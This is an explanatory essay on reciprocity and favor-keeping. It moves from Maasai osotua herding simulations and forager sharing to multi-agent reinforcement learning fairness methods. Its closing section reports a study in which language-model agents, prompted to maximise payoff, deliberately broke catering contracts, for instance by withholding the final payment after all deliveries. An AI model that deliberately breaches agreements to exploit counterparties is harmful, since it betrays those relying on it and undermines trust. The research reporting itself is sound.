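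They also lend animals under a separate arrangement called *esile*, or debt. The borrower must later return an animal at least as valuable. A lender who is never repaid may forgive the debt and from then on call the borrower *Pasile*, a mild rebuke meaning "one whose debt I have forgiven". The Samburu, who speak the same language, avoid such loans with brothers, in-laws and osotua partners because they couldn't argue with these people over a missed repayment.

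The Maasai therefore understand ledgers well but leave them out of some of their most important relationships. The anthropologist Lee Cronk wondered whether osotua helped herders survive, and proposed a computer model to Athena Aktipis. In *Principles of cooperation across systems*, Aktipis recalls being intrigued by how simple the rules were.

### Two herders and a drought

In a 2011 model by Aktipis, Cronk and a colleague, two families each start with 70 cattle and need at least 64 to live on. Herds grow by about 3.4% a year. Each year, each family has a 10% chance of a disaster, such as drought or disease, that kills about 30% of its herd. A family drops out if its herd is below 64 for two years in a row.

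These figures come from field data on East African herds. Ten years of growth multiply a herd by 1.40, and one average disaster multiplies it by 0.70, so a typical herd ends the decade at 98% of its original size. Without help, an average disaster in any of the first six years is fatal, because the herd can't get back to 64 by the following year. The chance of at least one disaster in those six years is 47%.

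In 2016 the researchers compared osotua with a debt rule modeled on esile. The table sets out how the two rules work.

| | Need-based rule | Debt-based rule |
|---|---|---|
| When to ask | The herd is below 64 | The herd is below 64 |
| How much to ask for | Enough to reach 64 | Enough to reach 64 |
| When to give | The giver has more than 64 | The partner has repaid earlier loans and is in good standing |
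| How much to give | The amount requested, or whatever the giver can spare | The amount requested, up to the credit the giver allows |
| What happens next | Nobody owes anything | The receiver repays once it can do so without falling below 64 |
| If nothing comes back | The partnership continues | After five years, the giver never lends to that partner again |

Suppose Ana and Ben each have 77 cattle after three good years, and a drought then reduces Ana's herd to 54. She asks Ben for ten. He can spare 13, so he gives her ten and keeps 67. Both families carry on, but Ana's would have failed without his help.

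Pairs that followed the need-based rule kept their herds much longer than pairs that never exchanged anything. Transfers helped only when they went to families in need. Herders who asked for a fixed number of animals at a fixed rate, or gave fixed amounts whatever their own situation, survived no better than herders who shared nothing, and sometimes worse.

The debt rule pooled risk better than no transfers, as the Human Generosity Project's *What are “Need-Based Transfers”?* explains, but not as well as need-based giving. Aktipis told the John Templeton Foundation that the team was shocked to find that need-based giving did better under nearly every setting they tried.

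Lightner, Pisor and Hagen (2023), in *In need-based sharing, sharing is more important than need*, rebuilt the 2011 model and simulated the herders over 50 years. About a quarter survived when everyone refused to share. Pairs that shared did clearly better, and groups of 16 did better than pairs.

The advantage of need-based giving over the debt rule shrinks when herders have more people to turn to. Aktipis and Cronk also worked on a model of whole networks of households, in which one disaster in ten struck everyone at once. A need-based network beat a debt-based one in about 55% of random comparisons with 30 households and about 52% with 100, where 50% would mean no difference. Across hundreds of combinations of settings, the debt rule never had a reliable advantage.

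Neither rule helped when most disasters struck all households at once, because nobody had cattle to spare. Between the late 19th and early 20th centuries, drought and epidemics caused a catastrophe that the Maasai call *Emutai*, or "the wiping out", and relations between families broke down. Herders often look for osotua partners in areas with different risks, so that both are less likely to lose their animals at the same time.

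### Why the debt rule loses herds

After the drought, Ana has 64 cattle and owes Ben ten. Her herd grows by about two a year, so she needs about five years to repay him. The chance of another disaster in that time is 41%, and if one comes, Ben will refuse to help because she still owes him. If she had borrowed 15, repayment would take about seven years, but he would cut her off for good after five, even if she handed over every animal she could spare.

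Under the debt rule, Ben refuses to help an unlucky partner just as he would a dishonest one. In the donation game, he could stop helping a partner who owed him too much without endangering anyone, and the partner lost only one favor with each refusal. Here, a refusal can leave Ana's family without a livelihood, and then the family can't help Ben after his next disaster.

When the researchers varied the repayment deadline from one year to 50, survival changed little, probably because borrowers still couldn't get a second loan while the first was unpaid. A higher debt limit would help more. If Ben let Ana owe him for several disasters at once, keeping count would lead to the same transfers as osotua until she reached the limit.

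But the limit would have to be large. Over 50 years each family can expect five disasters, and the difference between two families' totals has a standard deviation of three. If a family needs ten cattle after each disaster, a limit of 30 would still stop help between many honest partners. Thirty cattle is also nearly half the smallest herd a family can live on. A limit low enough to deter cheats would leave honest families without insurance for their worst years.

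Some people pay for insurance all their lives and never claim. A ledger would record this as a loss, even though being insured made them safer. The simulations are therefore good evidence against strict repayment when losses are large, random and dangerous. They are much less relevant to neighbors who trade haircuts for baking, where refusing a favor threatens nobody's survival.

### False claims of need

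A weakness of need-based giving is that a herder can claim to need cattle when he doesn't. Lightner and colleagues tested such false requests, which they call greedy, separately from refusals to help, which they call stingy. Stinginess always lowered survival, especially in larger groups. Greed did little or no harm, even when herders with enough cattle asked for more every year, as long as families in real need kept asking too.

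Greed does so little harm partly because givers never let a gift take their herd below 64 cattle, so a false request takes only what they can spare. But refusing a real request can destroy a herd the refuser could have drawn on later. So if Ana can't tell whether Ben's need is real, she has good reason to give.

That conclusion depends on the model's assumption that all members of a group are equally greedy, so cattle that leave Ana's herd for no good reason tend to come back the same way. If Ben alone lies, she fares much worse. Starting from 77 cattle, she would give him 13 in the first year and then all of her herd's growth, about two a year. After 20 more years without a disaster, he would have taken about 56, and she would still have 64, with nothing in reserve for a drought. The giving rule prevents Ben from ruining her directly, but it doesn't limit her total loss.

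Real herders have other protections. Osotua partners know each other well, often from childhood, and both treat the obligation with great respect and restraint. Cattle are also hard to hide. Scott Claessens and colleagues tested whether this matters in *Need-based transfer systems are more vulnerable to cheating when resources are hidden* (2021), using a game based on the two rules. In three experiments with about 200 people in total, participants whose resources were hidden were more likely to ask for help they didn't need and to refuse help they were able to give. An agent that holds its wealth in a private account lacks the protection that visible resources provide.

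People also differ in how strictly they judge need. Lightner and colleagues asked 218 Maasai in northern Tanzania how many of 20 imaginary cows they would give an osotua partner who requested some. They offered an average of 2.8 if the partner had lost cattle in a drought and 2.4 if he wanted to pay bridewealth for a second wife, a request that only one of the 218 refused altogether. Promising imaginary cows is easier than giving real ones, but the small difference suggests that need in this community means more than survival. Cronk had found that asking for cattle to pay a second wife's bridewealth was unthinkable among the Mukogodo Maasai in Kenya, who are much poorer.

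Participants also had a saying that a cow given in osotua will come back someday, if not from the same partner then from another. They did expect some return, but not from anyone in particular. Those who named more close partners reported less trouble getting enough food. The partnerships may have protected them from food shortages, or people with enough food may have attracted partners more easily.

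### Do foragers keep count?

Evidence from hunter-gatherers suggests that giving and receiving go together. Sharing food makes sense for them because hunting is unreliable. Gurven and Jaeggi (2015), in *Food Sharing*, report that Hadza hunters in Tanzania kill large game on only 4% of their trips, while hunters in the American tropics succeed on 35% to 60% of theirs. If six foragers each come home empty-handed 60% of the time but pool what they catch, all six go without only about 5% of the time.

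Several motives could produce such sharing. People may favor relatives, repay those who fed them, or show off their skill. They may also give because keeping the food would provoke a fight, which researchers call tolerated scrounging. To separate these explanations, Jaeggi and Gurven combined results from 32 populations of human foragers and other primates in 2013. The correlation between food given and food received was 0.20 by their most cautious measure and 0.48 by their least cautious. A partner's past giving therefore accounted for between 4% and 23% of the variation in what that partner received. Reciprocity mattered about as much as kinship or tolerated scrounging.

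The effect was similar in humans and other primates, although the reviews Carter describes mostly find reciprocity absent or very rare in other animals. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as reciprocity. A correlation shows that two individuals give to each other, but not that either would stop if the other did. Neighbors who camp together or like each other could show the same pattern without remembering past meals. Gurven and Jaeggi therefore caution that such pairs may not literally keep score.

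Crittenden and Zes (2015), in *Food Sharing among Hadza Hunter-Gatherer Children*, found that the children favored relatives, but that most sharing pairs gave in both directions whether or not they were related. Relatives who share may therefore also be reciprocating, so kinship may not explain all sharing within families.

Other findings are harder to explain by people keeping count. Good hunters often spend years giving away more than they get, and families with many children receive more than they give. Some groups may judge partners more by how hard they work than by how much food they bring back, so an unlucky hunt counts less against them. In an experiment, Agta hunter-gatherers in the Philippines divided resources with camp-mates. They often gave to those in need and favored less cooperative people over more cooperative ones, but they also gave to relatives and to people who gave to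 them.

The same group can follow different rules in different places. The Ache of Paraguay share the same kinds of game differently on a hunting trek than in their larger permanent settlement. Gurven (2004), in *To give and to give not*, treats variation within groups, as well as between them, as something a theory of sharing has to explain. Sahlins's idea of social distance can't explain the Ache case by itself, since they are just as closely related in the settlement as on a trek.

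### Friends who would rather not be repaid

The psychologists Margaret Clark and Judson Mills found that keeping count can put people off. They distinguished communal relationships, in which people help because the other person needs it, from exchange relationships, in which people help to repay past help or to get help in return later.

In an experiment published in 1979, unmarried male students did a word task and could send spare letters to a woman working on the same task. Some were told that she was single, new to the university and keen to meet people. The others were told that she was married and that her husband would soon pick her up. She thanked each man for his help and, in half the cases, gave him one of her points in return. When she repaid them, the men who thought she was married liked her more, while those who thought she was single liked her less.

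A second experiment, with women, tested how requests affected liking. If the other woman helped them and then asked for something back, participants who expected an exchange relationship liked her more, while those who expected a communal one liked her less. If she asked without having helped first, only participants who expected an exchange relationship liked her less.

Clark later tested whether people keep the records needed to split a reward fairly. Pairs took turns circling number sequences on a sheet and then divided a joint reward. If the partners used different colored pens, they could see afterwards who had found which sequences. Strangers with no wish for a closer relationship usually picked a different color from their partner's, whereas people who hoped to become friends usually picked the same color, which left no record. In another study, participants could check a signal light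 about a partner in the next room. Friends checked more often than strangers when the light would mean that the partner needed help, but less often when it would mean that the partner had contributed to their joint task.

These experiments were mostly short meetings between American students, some of whom wanted to make a good impression, so they don't show whether friends ignore an imbalance that lasts for years. A friend who never counts individual favors may still notice that the help always goes one way. Li and colleagues compare this kind of rough sense of fairness to CURE. But the experiments do show that repaying a favor promptly can offend, and that people can attend to each other's needs instead of tracking debts. An agent that announces a friend's balance after every favor might therefore lose the friend, even if it is perfectly fair.

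### Using both rules

People often use both rules, depending on whether they could have seen the need coming. Ranchers in the American Southwest trade days of work at branding time and expect their neighbors to return the help. When a rancher gets hurt or falls ill, the same neighbors help without recording a debt, expecting only that someone would do as much for them. The Human Generosity Project similarly attributes the Maasai's use of both osotua and debt to the fact that people can plan exchanges for predictable needs but can't plan for a disaster.

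Ana could count ordinary favors with Ben up to a limit and leave emergencies off the ledger, giving only what she could spare. If Ben broke his leg in June, her help wouldn't use up the credit he needs at harvest. To stop him from calling everything an emergency, she could cap her emergency help as well, but he would then lose his protection after a run of bad luck.

They would still have to agree on what counts as unpredictable. If Ben never services his truck, each breakdown surprises him, even though Ana could have predicted it.

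## Building the imbalance into a learning agent's reward

In the methods described so far, a designer or a community decides in advance when an agent should help. An agent can also learn this by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives a number called a reward. It gradually adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, to collect more reward. If several agents learn together and each receives only its own reward, they tend to take whatever they can, which leaves all of them worse off. A designer can counter this by adding a term to each agent's reward that depends on how the others are doing. The agent then has to learn how to respond to an imbalance.

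### Penalties for being ahead or behind

The best-known term of this kind comes from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, who published it in 1999 as a model of people who dislike unequal outcomes. For two people, it is

utility = own payoff − α × (amount behind) − β × (amount ahead).

Only one of the two penalties applies at a time. In a larger group, each penalty averages over all the other members. Researchers informally call the first penalty envy and the second guilt, although a program with these penalties needn't feel anything. The preference as a whole is called inequity aversion.

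Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted the formula to learning agents. In a long game, Ana may earn a point now and Ben may earn one ten steps later, so comparing single steps would show inequality where there is hardly any. Each agent therefore has a running total that fades:

new total = decay × old total + latest reward.

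At every step, an agent receives a penalty for the difference between its total and the others' totals. Hughes and colleagues got their strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

To see what these weights do, suppose Ana earns 1 at every step, Ben earns nothing, and the decay is 0.9, a value chosen for easy arithmetic. Ana's total rises toward 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, while Ben's stays at zero.

| | Ana | Ben |
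|---|---|---|
| Reward per step | 1 | 0 |
| Running total in the long run | 10 | 0 |
| Penalty per step | 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 | 5 × 10 = 50 |
| Reward after the penalty | 0.5 | −50 |

Ana still does better by taking, because she would get 0 if she stopped. Ben loses 50 per step, so he has a very strong reason to close the gap if he can.

Like a ledger, this method keeps a running record of an imbalance and penalizes agents more as the imbalance grows, but it compares earnings rather than favors. If Ben finds ten apples that Ana could never have reached, she receives the envy penalty although he took nothing from her. If a poor agent accepts a favor from a rich one and is still poorer afterwards, it receives no guilt penalty, although it owes a favor.

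The penalty also has no cutoff. Each point that Ana earns raises her total by 1 at first, then by 0.9, 0.81 and so on as it fades. These amounts sum to 10, so with a guilt weight of 0.05, each point eventually reduces her reward by 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. The reduction is the same for her first point and her thousandth, so if taking from Ben is worthwhile once, it is always worthwhile. With a guilt weight above 0.1, she would gain nothing by getting ahead, even harmlessly.

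A designer could add a cutoff by applying guilt, with a large weight, only to the part of the gap above a limit, say 3. But because the totals fade, this would limit how fast Ana takes from Ben, not how much she takes altogether. She could earn 0.3 more than him at every step without the gap between the faded totals ever exceeding 3, and after 1,000 steps she would be 300 points ahead.

### What the agents learned

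Hughes and colleagues tested the penalties in two games with five agents each. In Cleanup, agents pick apples worth 1 point each from a field. Waste collects in the water supply, and too much of it stops apples from growing. An agent has to leave the field to clean up, which earns nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more of them remain nearby, and never grow back in an area that agents have stripped bare. In both games, an agent can fire a beam that takes 50 points from another agent and 1 point from the agent that fired it.

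Ordinary learners did badly in both Cleanup and Harvest. When all five agents in Cleanup had the guilt penalty, two of them consistently cleaned up large amounts of waste, and the group earned far more. Envy didn't help there. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, while envy helped much more, even when just one of the five agents had it. The envious agent fined the others for taking too many apples.

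The difference comes from what each game requires. In Cleanup, the quickest way for an agent to reduce its lead is to clean, since this makes apples grow for the others. Fining idle agents doesn't make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, agents only have to hold back, and a fine can follow immediately after they take too much. In both games, the benefits disappeared when the researchers delayed the penalties.

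Fines restore balance by destroying earnings. In the example with Ana and Ben, one fine lowers her total from 10 to −40, which ends his envy at once and keeps her behind him for about 15 steps. She earns 15 points in that time, but the fine has destroyed 51. Hughes and colleagues report that the group in Harvest lost large amounts of its earnings to fines. In a simpler game, they put two agents in separate rooms and gave one of them a button that removed the richer agent's remaining apples. Envious agents pressed it even though they gained no apples.

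Guilt has the opposite weakness. An agent with guilt alone restrains itself but has no reason to respond when others take from it. Hughes and colleagues call their guilty agents "quite exploitable" because the group cooperated only if every member had the guilt penalty.

### Learners with an explicit limit

Lerer and Peysakhovich, two researchers at Facebook, had already built learning agents with a cutoff in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017). They did not change the reward, but used a running record to decide when the agent should switch between two policies, a method they called approximate Markov tit-for-tat.

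The agent first practices against copies of itself. It learns a cooperative policy when both copies receive the sum of the two rewards, and a selfish policy when each receives only its own. With an unknown partner, it starts with the cooperative policy. After each of the partner's moves, it simulates the game many times from that move and from the move a cooperator would have made, to estimate how much more the partner gained. It adds this gain to a running debit. Once the debit passes a limit, the agent plays selfishly for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained. Then it resets the debit to zero and cooperates again.

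In Coins, one of the test games, two players collect colored coins on a small grid. A player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's color, the other player loses 2 points. The table compares three policies.

| Policy | Points with a copy of itself | Points against a defector, compared with defecting too | What a partner gains by always cooperating instead of always defecting |
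|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 68 | −58 | −41 |
| Always defect | 2 | 0 | −58 |
| Approximate Markov tit-for-tat | 63 | −16 | 33 |

The agent lost much less to a defector than an unconditional cooperator did, and its partners did better by cooperating. Counting gains instead of forbidden moves was important because a partner may harmlessly reach its own coin by an unexpected route. An agent that treated every unexpected move as a betrayal and never forgave it scored only 2 with a copy of itself.

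Lerer and Peysakhovich also trained a selfish learner against a fixed partner. It learned to exploit an unconditional cooperator but to cooperate with approximate Markov tit-for-tat. A learner is a harder test of a strategy than a fixed defector, because it can look for other ways to cheat.

The limit has two gaps. First, the debit records what the partner gained rather than what the agent lost, so a stolen coin adds about 1 to the debit but takes 2 from the agent. Second, the agent clears the debit after each punishment, even if the partner has repaid nothing. In an endless game, a constant defector can therefore exploit the agent every time the agent returns to cooperation, whereas a CURE agent keeps the unpaid favors on its count. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest making each punishment harsher than the last. If punishments started at ten steps and doubled in length each time, a game of 10,000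 steps would have room for only about ten rounds of exploitation.

### Judging a partner by results

To calculate a debit, the agent has to see what its partner does. *Consequentialist conditional cooperation in social dilemmas with imperfect information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) removes this requirement with an agent that tracks only its own rewards. The agent cooperates while its average reward is above a threshold and plays selfishly while the average is below it.

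The threshold lies between the average the agent would earn if both players cooperated and the average it would earn by cooperating with a defector. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, these averages are 3 and 0. If the agent gives the lower figure a weight of 5%, the threshold is 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 0 = 2.85. Against a constant defector, Ana's average falls below this immediately, so she stops cooperating. Ben can get her to start again sooner by doing her extra favors, which Peysakhovich and Lerer call "giving flowers to apologize".

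They proved that, in the long run, such an agent reaches full cooperation with a cooperator. A partner whose behavior keeps the agent below its threshold eventually earns no more than it would from mutual defection. But a partner can defect just rarely enough to stay within the threshold. If Ben defects in slightly under 5% of rounds, Ana keeps cooperating and averages about 2.85, far more than the 1 she would get from mutual defection. After 10,000 rounds, however, he is about 2,500 points ahead, and his lead keeps growing as long as the game lasts because the threshold limits only her average loss.

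The agents played a game called Fishery, in which two players on opposite sides of a lake can't see each other. Young fish are worth 1, but if a player leaves them alone, they swim across and become worth 3 to the other player. The agents kept cooperating with cooperators and soon stopped defectors from fully exploiting them.

They had more trouble when losses depended on luck. Peysakhovich and Lerer changed the video game Pong so that a player who scored gained 1 point and the other player lost 2. In a riskier version, the other player had a 10% chance of losing 20 points and otherwise lost nothing, so the average loss was the same. The figures show each policy's score against a defector, relative to the score from defecting too.

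| Policy | Standard version | Risky version |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | −18.4 | −23.6 |
| Watch own earnings | −4.6 | −12.2 |
| Approximate Markov tit-for-tat | −5.2 | −3.1 |

In the risky version, an agent that watched only its earnings could miss a defector for a long time because the losses were rare. Its partners also did better by defecting. The other agent estimated the average effect of each move, so it didn't have to wait for losses to occur. But these estimates require simulating the game at every step, which takes much more computing power and a good model of the game.

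People often judge by results too. In an experiment that Peysakhovich and Lerer describe, one player chose between a die that usually split some money fairly and a die that usually split it unfairly. The other players responded strongly to how the die landed, even though the first player controlled only which die to roll.

### A balance that rewards reciprocity

Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, object that inequity-averse agents may limit the harm they do but can't regulate others. That is true of guilt, but envious agents did regulate others in Harvest, where they could fine them. Zhou, Hong and Kao's own agents, called Reciprocators, reward and punish others through a game's ordinary actions.

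A Reciprocator's record of a partner goes up when the partner's actions raise the Reciprocator's expected future reward, and down when its own actions raise the partner's. At each step it receives a bonus:

bonus = record before the move × effect of the move on the partner.

Say Ben does Ana a favor that raises her expected reward by 3, so her record of him is 3. If she then raises his expected reward by 3, she gets a bonus of 9, and the record returns to zero because it subtracts her effect on him. Without that subtraction, a single favor from Ben would keep rewarding her generosity forever. If Ben had hurt her by 3 instead, the record would be −3, and she would earn the same bonus by hurting him by 3.

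This resembles a ledger that counts benefits, but it measures each effect against what the partner usually does. If Ben always refuses, refusal becomes the baseline, and further refusals no longer add to his debt. Likewise, a partner who always helps eventually stops earning credit. Zhou and colleagues slow these shifts in the baseline by estimating it from several past episodes, partly so that a partner can't manipulate it as easily.

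In the repeated prisoner's dilemma and Coins, Reciprocators led purely self-interested learners toward cooperation. They also resisted exploitation by learners with more complex methods for influencing their opponents. However, all of these partners could learn. The bonus encourages an agent to make defection less profitable, which does not change the behavior of a partner that never learns.

### Agents with unequal opportunities

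Comparing earnings is misleading when agents have different opportunities. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two prisoners, one of whom (Ben in the table) has an earlier conviction that adds five years to any sentence. The table also shows each prisoner's outcomes on a scale from their own worst possible sentence (0) to their best (1).

| Outcome | Ana's sentence | Ben's sentence | Ana's score | Ben's score |
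|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 year | 6 years | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Only Ben defects | 3 years | 5 years | 0 | 1 |
| Only Ana defects | 0 years | 8 years | 1 | 0 |
| Both defect | 2 years | 7 years | 0.33 | 0.33 |

If Ben betrays Ana, the scores correctly show that he has exploited her, even though she still gets a shorter sentence than he does. If the penalties were based on years alone, she would get the guilt penalty for being better off, and he would get the envy penalty.

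Demir and colleagues therefore compare each agent's running total with its own highest and lowest totals so far. They also give heavier penalties to agents that can affect the others more. Agents no longer need to see everyone's rewards, because they observe the agents nearby and ask them for their latest estimates of the rest. This method assumes that everyone reports honestly.

In a version of Harvest with ten agents, five earned 1.5 per apple and five earned 0.5. Under ordinary inequity aversion, the envy penalty on the low earners was so heavy that they stopped moving, and the high earners collected the remaining apples. Under a related method that steers agents toward a target ratio between their own rewards and other agents', low earners singled out high earners to attack. With the corrections, both groups cooperated and neither singled out the other.

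However, the corrected comparison can hide exploitation. Suppose Ana takes nearly everything and earns a steady 1 per step, while Ben earns a steady 0.1. Both totals keep rising toward their long-run levels, so each agent is always at the top of its own range, and the comparison shows no gap. Demir and colleagues trained all the agents in a group together and didn't test the method against fixed defectors.

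### Combining generosity with fairness

Inequity aversion does nothing for an agent that wants everyone to have more. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined altruism and fairness in a single formula:

utility = (*a* × own return^ρ + (1 − *a*) × other's return^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Here, *a* sets how selfish the agent is, and a smaller ρ gives equality more weight. With *a* = 0.5 and ρ = 1, the agent values 5 each the same as 10 for one player and nothing for the other. With ρ = 0.5, the equal split is still worth 5, but the unequal one is worth only 2.5. Because the formula uses the agents' future returns, training can account for a gap before it appears.

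In Cleanup, Wei and colleagues used two agents and made the cleaning beam fail half the time. Both agents did a substantial share of the cleaning in nine of ten training runs, compared with two of ten under inequity aversion. The group also earned more than twice as much. Ordinary learners always ended up with one cleaner and one free rider, even when both received the average of their rewards.

In these runs, *a* was 0.3 and ρ was 0.2, so an agent assigns a value of 1.68 to getting nothing while its partner gets 10, and 0.02 to getting 10 while its partner gets nothing. It would much rather be exploited than exploit, which leaves it poorly protected against a partner that only takes. Wei and colleagues didn't test their agents against defectors, and they acknowledge that the agents tend not to punish free riders.

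*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (Tang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) addresses the opposite problem, that constant punishment can lower the punisher's own reward too much. Its agents learn to detect defection and judge how serious it is, and they vary the probability of punishing it. This greatly reduces punishment that lowers the punisher's reward and is ineffective. An envious agent in Harvest could also benefit from varying how often it punishes.

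### Resolving conflicts during training

Another approach changes how an agent learns but not its reward. An agent learns by making many small changes to the numbers that define its policy, and the gradient of an objective shows which changes would improve it fastest. In *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (Kim and Sycara, 2025), each agent calculates one gradient for its own expected reward and another for the group's average. If the two gradients conflict, the agent tries to improve whichever objective is currently lower, but leaves out any part of the change that would harm the other.

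Suppose two numbers define Ana's policy. Raising the first by a small unit adds 2 to her reward and doesn't affect the group. Raising the second by the same unit subtracts 1 from her reward and adds 1 to the group's average. If Ana is below average, she raises only the first number. If she is above average, she raises the second by 0.8 and the first by 0.4, which adds 0.8 to the group's average and leaves her own reward unchanged.

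The method is like a ledger that records only whether an agent is ahead of or behind the group. Kim and Sycara proved that small enough steps never lower either objective. If conflicts also keep recurring and the steps shrink at a suitable rate, an agent's reward converges to the group's average. When every agent learns this way, they all end up with the same reward.

In an uneven version of Coins, 15 of every 16 coins belonged to the green player. The method brought the two players to almost equal rewards. If each player collected only its own coins, green would earn 15 and red would earn 1 from every 16 coins. For each green coin that red takes instead, red gains 1 and green loses 3, so equalizing their earnings at 4.5 each reduces the total from 16 to 9. This outcome is fair when judged by earnings, but when judged by favors, green has given a great deal and received nothing.

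In Cleanup, agents trained with the method earned about as much as agents trained on the group's average reward, and they split the earnings much more evenly. Inequity-averse agents failed to learn the game. In Harvest, inequity-averse agents had the most equal earnings of any group but did poorly overall, so equality alone is a weak sign of cooperation.

Kim and Sycara didn't test the method against defectors, and the equality result assumes there are none. An agent that has fallen behind a defector also has little reason to fine it, because a fine immediately lowers the group's average.

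### Estimating rewards that no one else can see

Most of these methods let agents see each other's rewards, which is possible in a simulation but rarely elsewhere. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it sees and does. It then applies the same prediction to the other agents' situations to estimate what it would have earned in their place. An agent can't exaggerate its losses, because the others judge by what they observe. But if agents value things differently, the estimates reflect the observer's values rather than the partner's.

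The agents can also add an estimate of each agent's future earnings to its running total. Without this estimate, an agent that has just cleaned the river looks badly off because it has earned nothing yet, even if it is about to collect many apples. In Cleanup, groups that used inequity aversion with estimated rewards produced more than groups that saw the true rewards, and their worst-off member received more than twice as much. In Harvest, true rewards led to higher total earnings, but almost all the extra went to one agent.

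Hughes and colleagues' running totals reset every episode, so an agent that always does the unpleasant work starts each one looking even with the others. Mohamed and colleagues add a "standing ledger", which carries estimated rewards from one episode to the next. An agent that has been ahead then gets less credit for further gains. In a game called Escape Room, some agents have to pull a lever, at a loss to themselves, so that the rest can leave. With the ledger, the agents shared this job, whereas without it the same ones always did it.

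This method is the closest of the recent inequity-averse methods to a lasting ledger, but it counts earnings rather than favors and sets no limit at which an agent stops helping. Mohamed and colleagues set out to study conditions including restricted vision, repeated meetings and agents with different values, but not partners that always defect.

### Measuring guilt in people

Designers usually choose the weight on guilt by trying several values. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, tried to measure it instead, using existing data on 40 people who chose between a safe payoff and a 50–50 lottery. Sometimes the choice also determined what a partner received. Participants regularly rated their happiness from 0 to 100. Mehta and Shah estimated how much more a participant's happiness fell when a partner's bad result came from the participant's choice rather than the partner's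 own.

This kind of guilt depends on responsibility rather than on being ahead, so it is closer to a record of what an agent has done to others. In the simulation, two agents took turns choosing. If an agent chose the lottery and its partner received less than the lottery's average payoff, the agent's penalty was the weight times the shortfall.

| Weight on guilt | How often the agents chose the safe payoff |
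|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 15% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 1.118 (the estimate from people) | 46% |

People chose the safe payoff 48% of the time, and agents with the estimated weight came closest to that rate. But the estimate's standard error was 7.39, more than six times the estimate, so the data are almost equally compatible with a weight of zero. The units also don't match, because the estimate is in happiness points per bad result, while the simulation multiplies it by a shortfall in payoff. The close match is therefore weak evidence that the method can find the right amount of guilt. Mehta and Shah also trained the agents only once for each weight. The game had no defectors, and the partner who wasn't choosing could do nothing, so the experiment doesn't show what such an agent would do if someone exploited it.

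### Learning what a good reputation is worth

In *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026), the agent's reward is its own payoff, with nothing added. The agent learns how helping others now affects the help it will receive later.

In each round of their game, a giver decides how much to help a receiver, from nothing to the full amount. The receiver then posts a public rating of the giver, which future partners can see. A single act of help can therefore change a rating, which changes what a third agent does, which changes that agent's rating. Ordinary learners must discover these long chains of effects from their final payoffs, and they usually end up treating everyone alike. Lin and colleagues' agent builds a model of each other agent from its public behavior. It then works backward through the models to calculate the reciprocity gradient, which is how a small change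 in its own help or ratings would affect its future payoff.

Unlike the other methods from 2025 and 2026 that reshape rewards or training to promote fairness, this one was tested against constant defectors. In one test, the agent played with a defector and with a partner that helped more when both its own and the receiver's ratings were high. To do well, the agent had to earn a good rating and give good ratings to the partner that helped. It reached about 99% of a benchmark based on full cooperation, while two established learning methods settled on giving almost nothing. When each pair could meet only once in each role, so that nobody could directly repay a favor, the figure fell to 79%. The agent still varied its help with the receiver's rating, but it gave everyone the same rating.

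The agent learns to avoid being exploited because wasted favors lower its payoff, but nothing similar limits its own selfishness. In a version with prisoner's dilemma payoffs, Lin and colleagues paired it with two agents that followed a strict rule for judging others. The agent learned to defect against partners in good standing and collect the 5 points. It takes as many points as its partners' rules allow, whereas an agent with a guilt penalty might have passed up some of them.

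## Language-model agents with a record of past dealings

A designer can also build an agent from a language model without training it for one game, by describing the rules and history in words and asking for its next move. That text could state the agent's balance with each partner and a limit, but apparently no published experiment has tried this. Researchers have instead shown models a plain history, a reputation score or other agents' comments, and left the models to choose how to respond.

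### Breaking a contract and responding to a breach

Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, had Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol carry out catering contracts, with each model playing both the customer and the supplier. Each contract lasted 11 weeks. The customer paid in odd weeks and the supplier delivered in even weeks, so the last payment came after the last delivery. Both sides saw every payment and delivery but couldn't exchange messages. The researchers prompted each model to maximize its own payoff.

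In each role, each model played 180 contract games with a conditional partner, a program that kept to the contract until the model broke it and then stopped for good. The table shows the share of games in which the model broke the contract first.

| Model | As customer | As supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27.2% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44.4% | 16.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.0% | 28.9% |

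Bad luck explains few of these breaches. A benchmark supplier that always tried to comply failed to do so in only 2.8% of games, when prices rose or ingredients spoiled. The models also broke contracts about as often when the terms were easy to meet as when they were hard.

As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol typically withheld the final payment once it had received all the food. By then the supplier had nothing left to withhold, as in the last round of a repeated game. GPT-5.6 Sol kept to the contract in 83% of weeks, or almost exactly five payments out of six. Its breaches earned it about $22 more per contract than an honest customer earned.

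Sajja and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus 5.5, read the reasoning behind each first breach. It classified 93.6% of the customers' breaches as deliberate, averaged over the three models, but 55.6% of the suppliers'. Most of the suppliers' other breaches were planning failures, such as running out of ingredients. The customer figure leaves out 63 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 162 breaches, which had no usable reasoning.

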